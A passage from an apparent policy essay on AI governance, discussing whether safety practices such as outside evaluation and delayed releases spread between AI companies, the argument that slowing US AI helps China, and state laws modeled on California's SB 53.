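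Some evidence supports him. After Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, OpenAI quickly promised the same. But evaluators cost a company much less than a long delay does. When TechRadar looked into the pacing initiative, none of the companies that had endorsed it in September had named a model it would delay as part of it. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra later that month because of its own test results, and Anthropic postponed a training run in November, but no rival is known to have delayed a model in response to either decision. Cheaper practices seem to spread more easily, which is encouraging for a review that takes a few weeks, especially since companies can do much of it while they finish testing.

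For a country, the main worry is China. Sacks argued in August that an approval agency would "handicap the U.S. relative to China", as Fortune (2026) reported. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind without learning from American developers. They learn partly by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy, so the gap might stay about the same or even widen.

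This argument applies much better to a country than to a company. OpenAI and Anthropic don't need to copy each other to stay close, so one of them could lose customers to the other within weeks. The argument also applies better to release reviews than to limits on training, which ChinaTalk expects would use up some of the American lead. Chinese developers could still steal secrets from an unreleased model, so a company that holds a model back has to protect it well.

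American states have an easier choice, because a company can't move its customers out of California and has to follow Californian law to sell to them. New York and Illinois later passed laws based largely on SB 53, and Utah nearly did. Both laws copied SB 53's revenue threshold, so they have the same gap for start-ups without sales.
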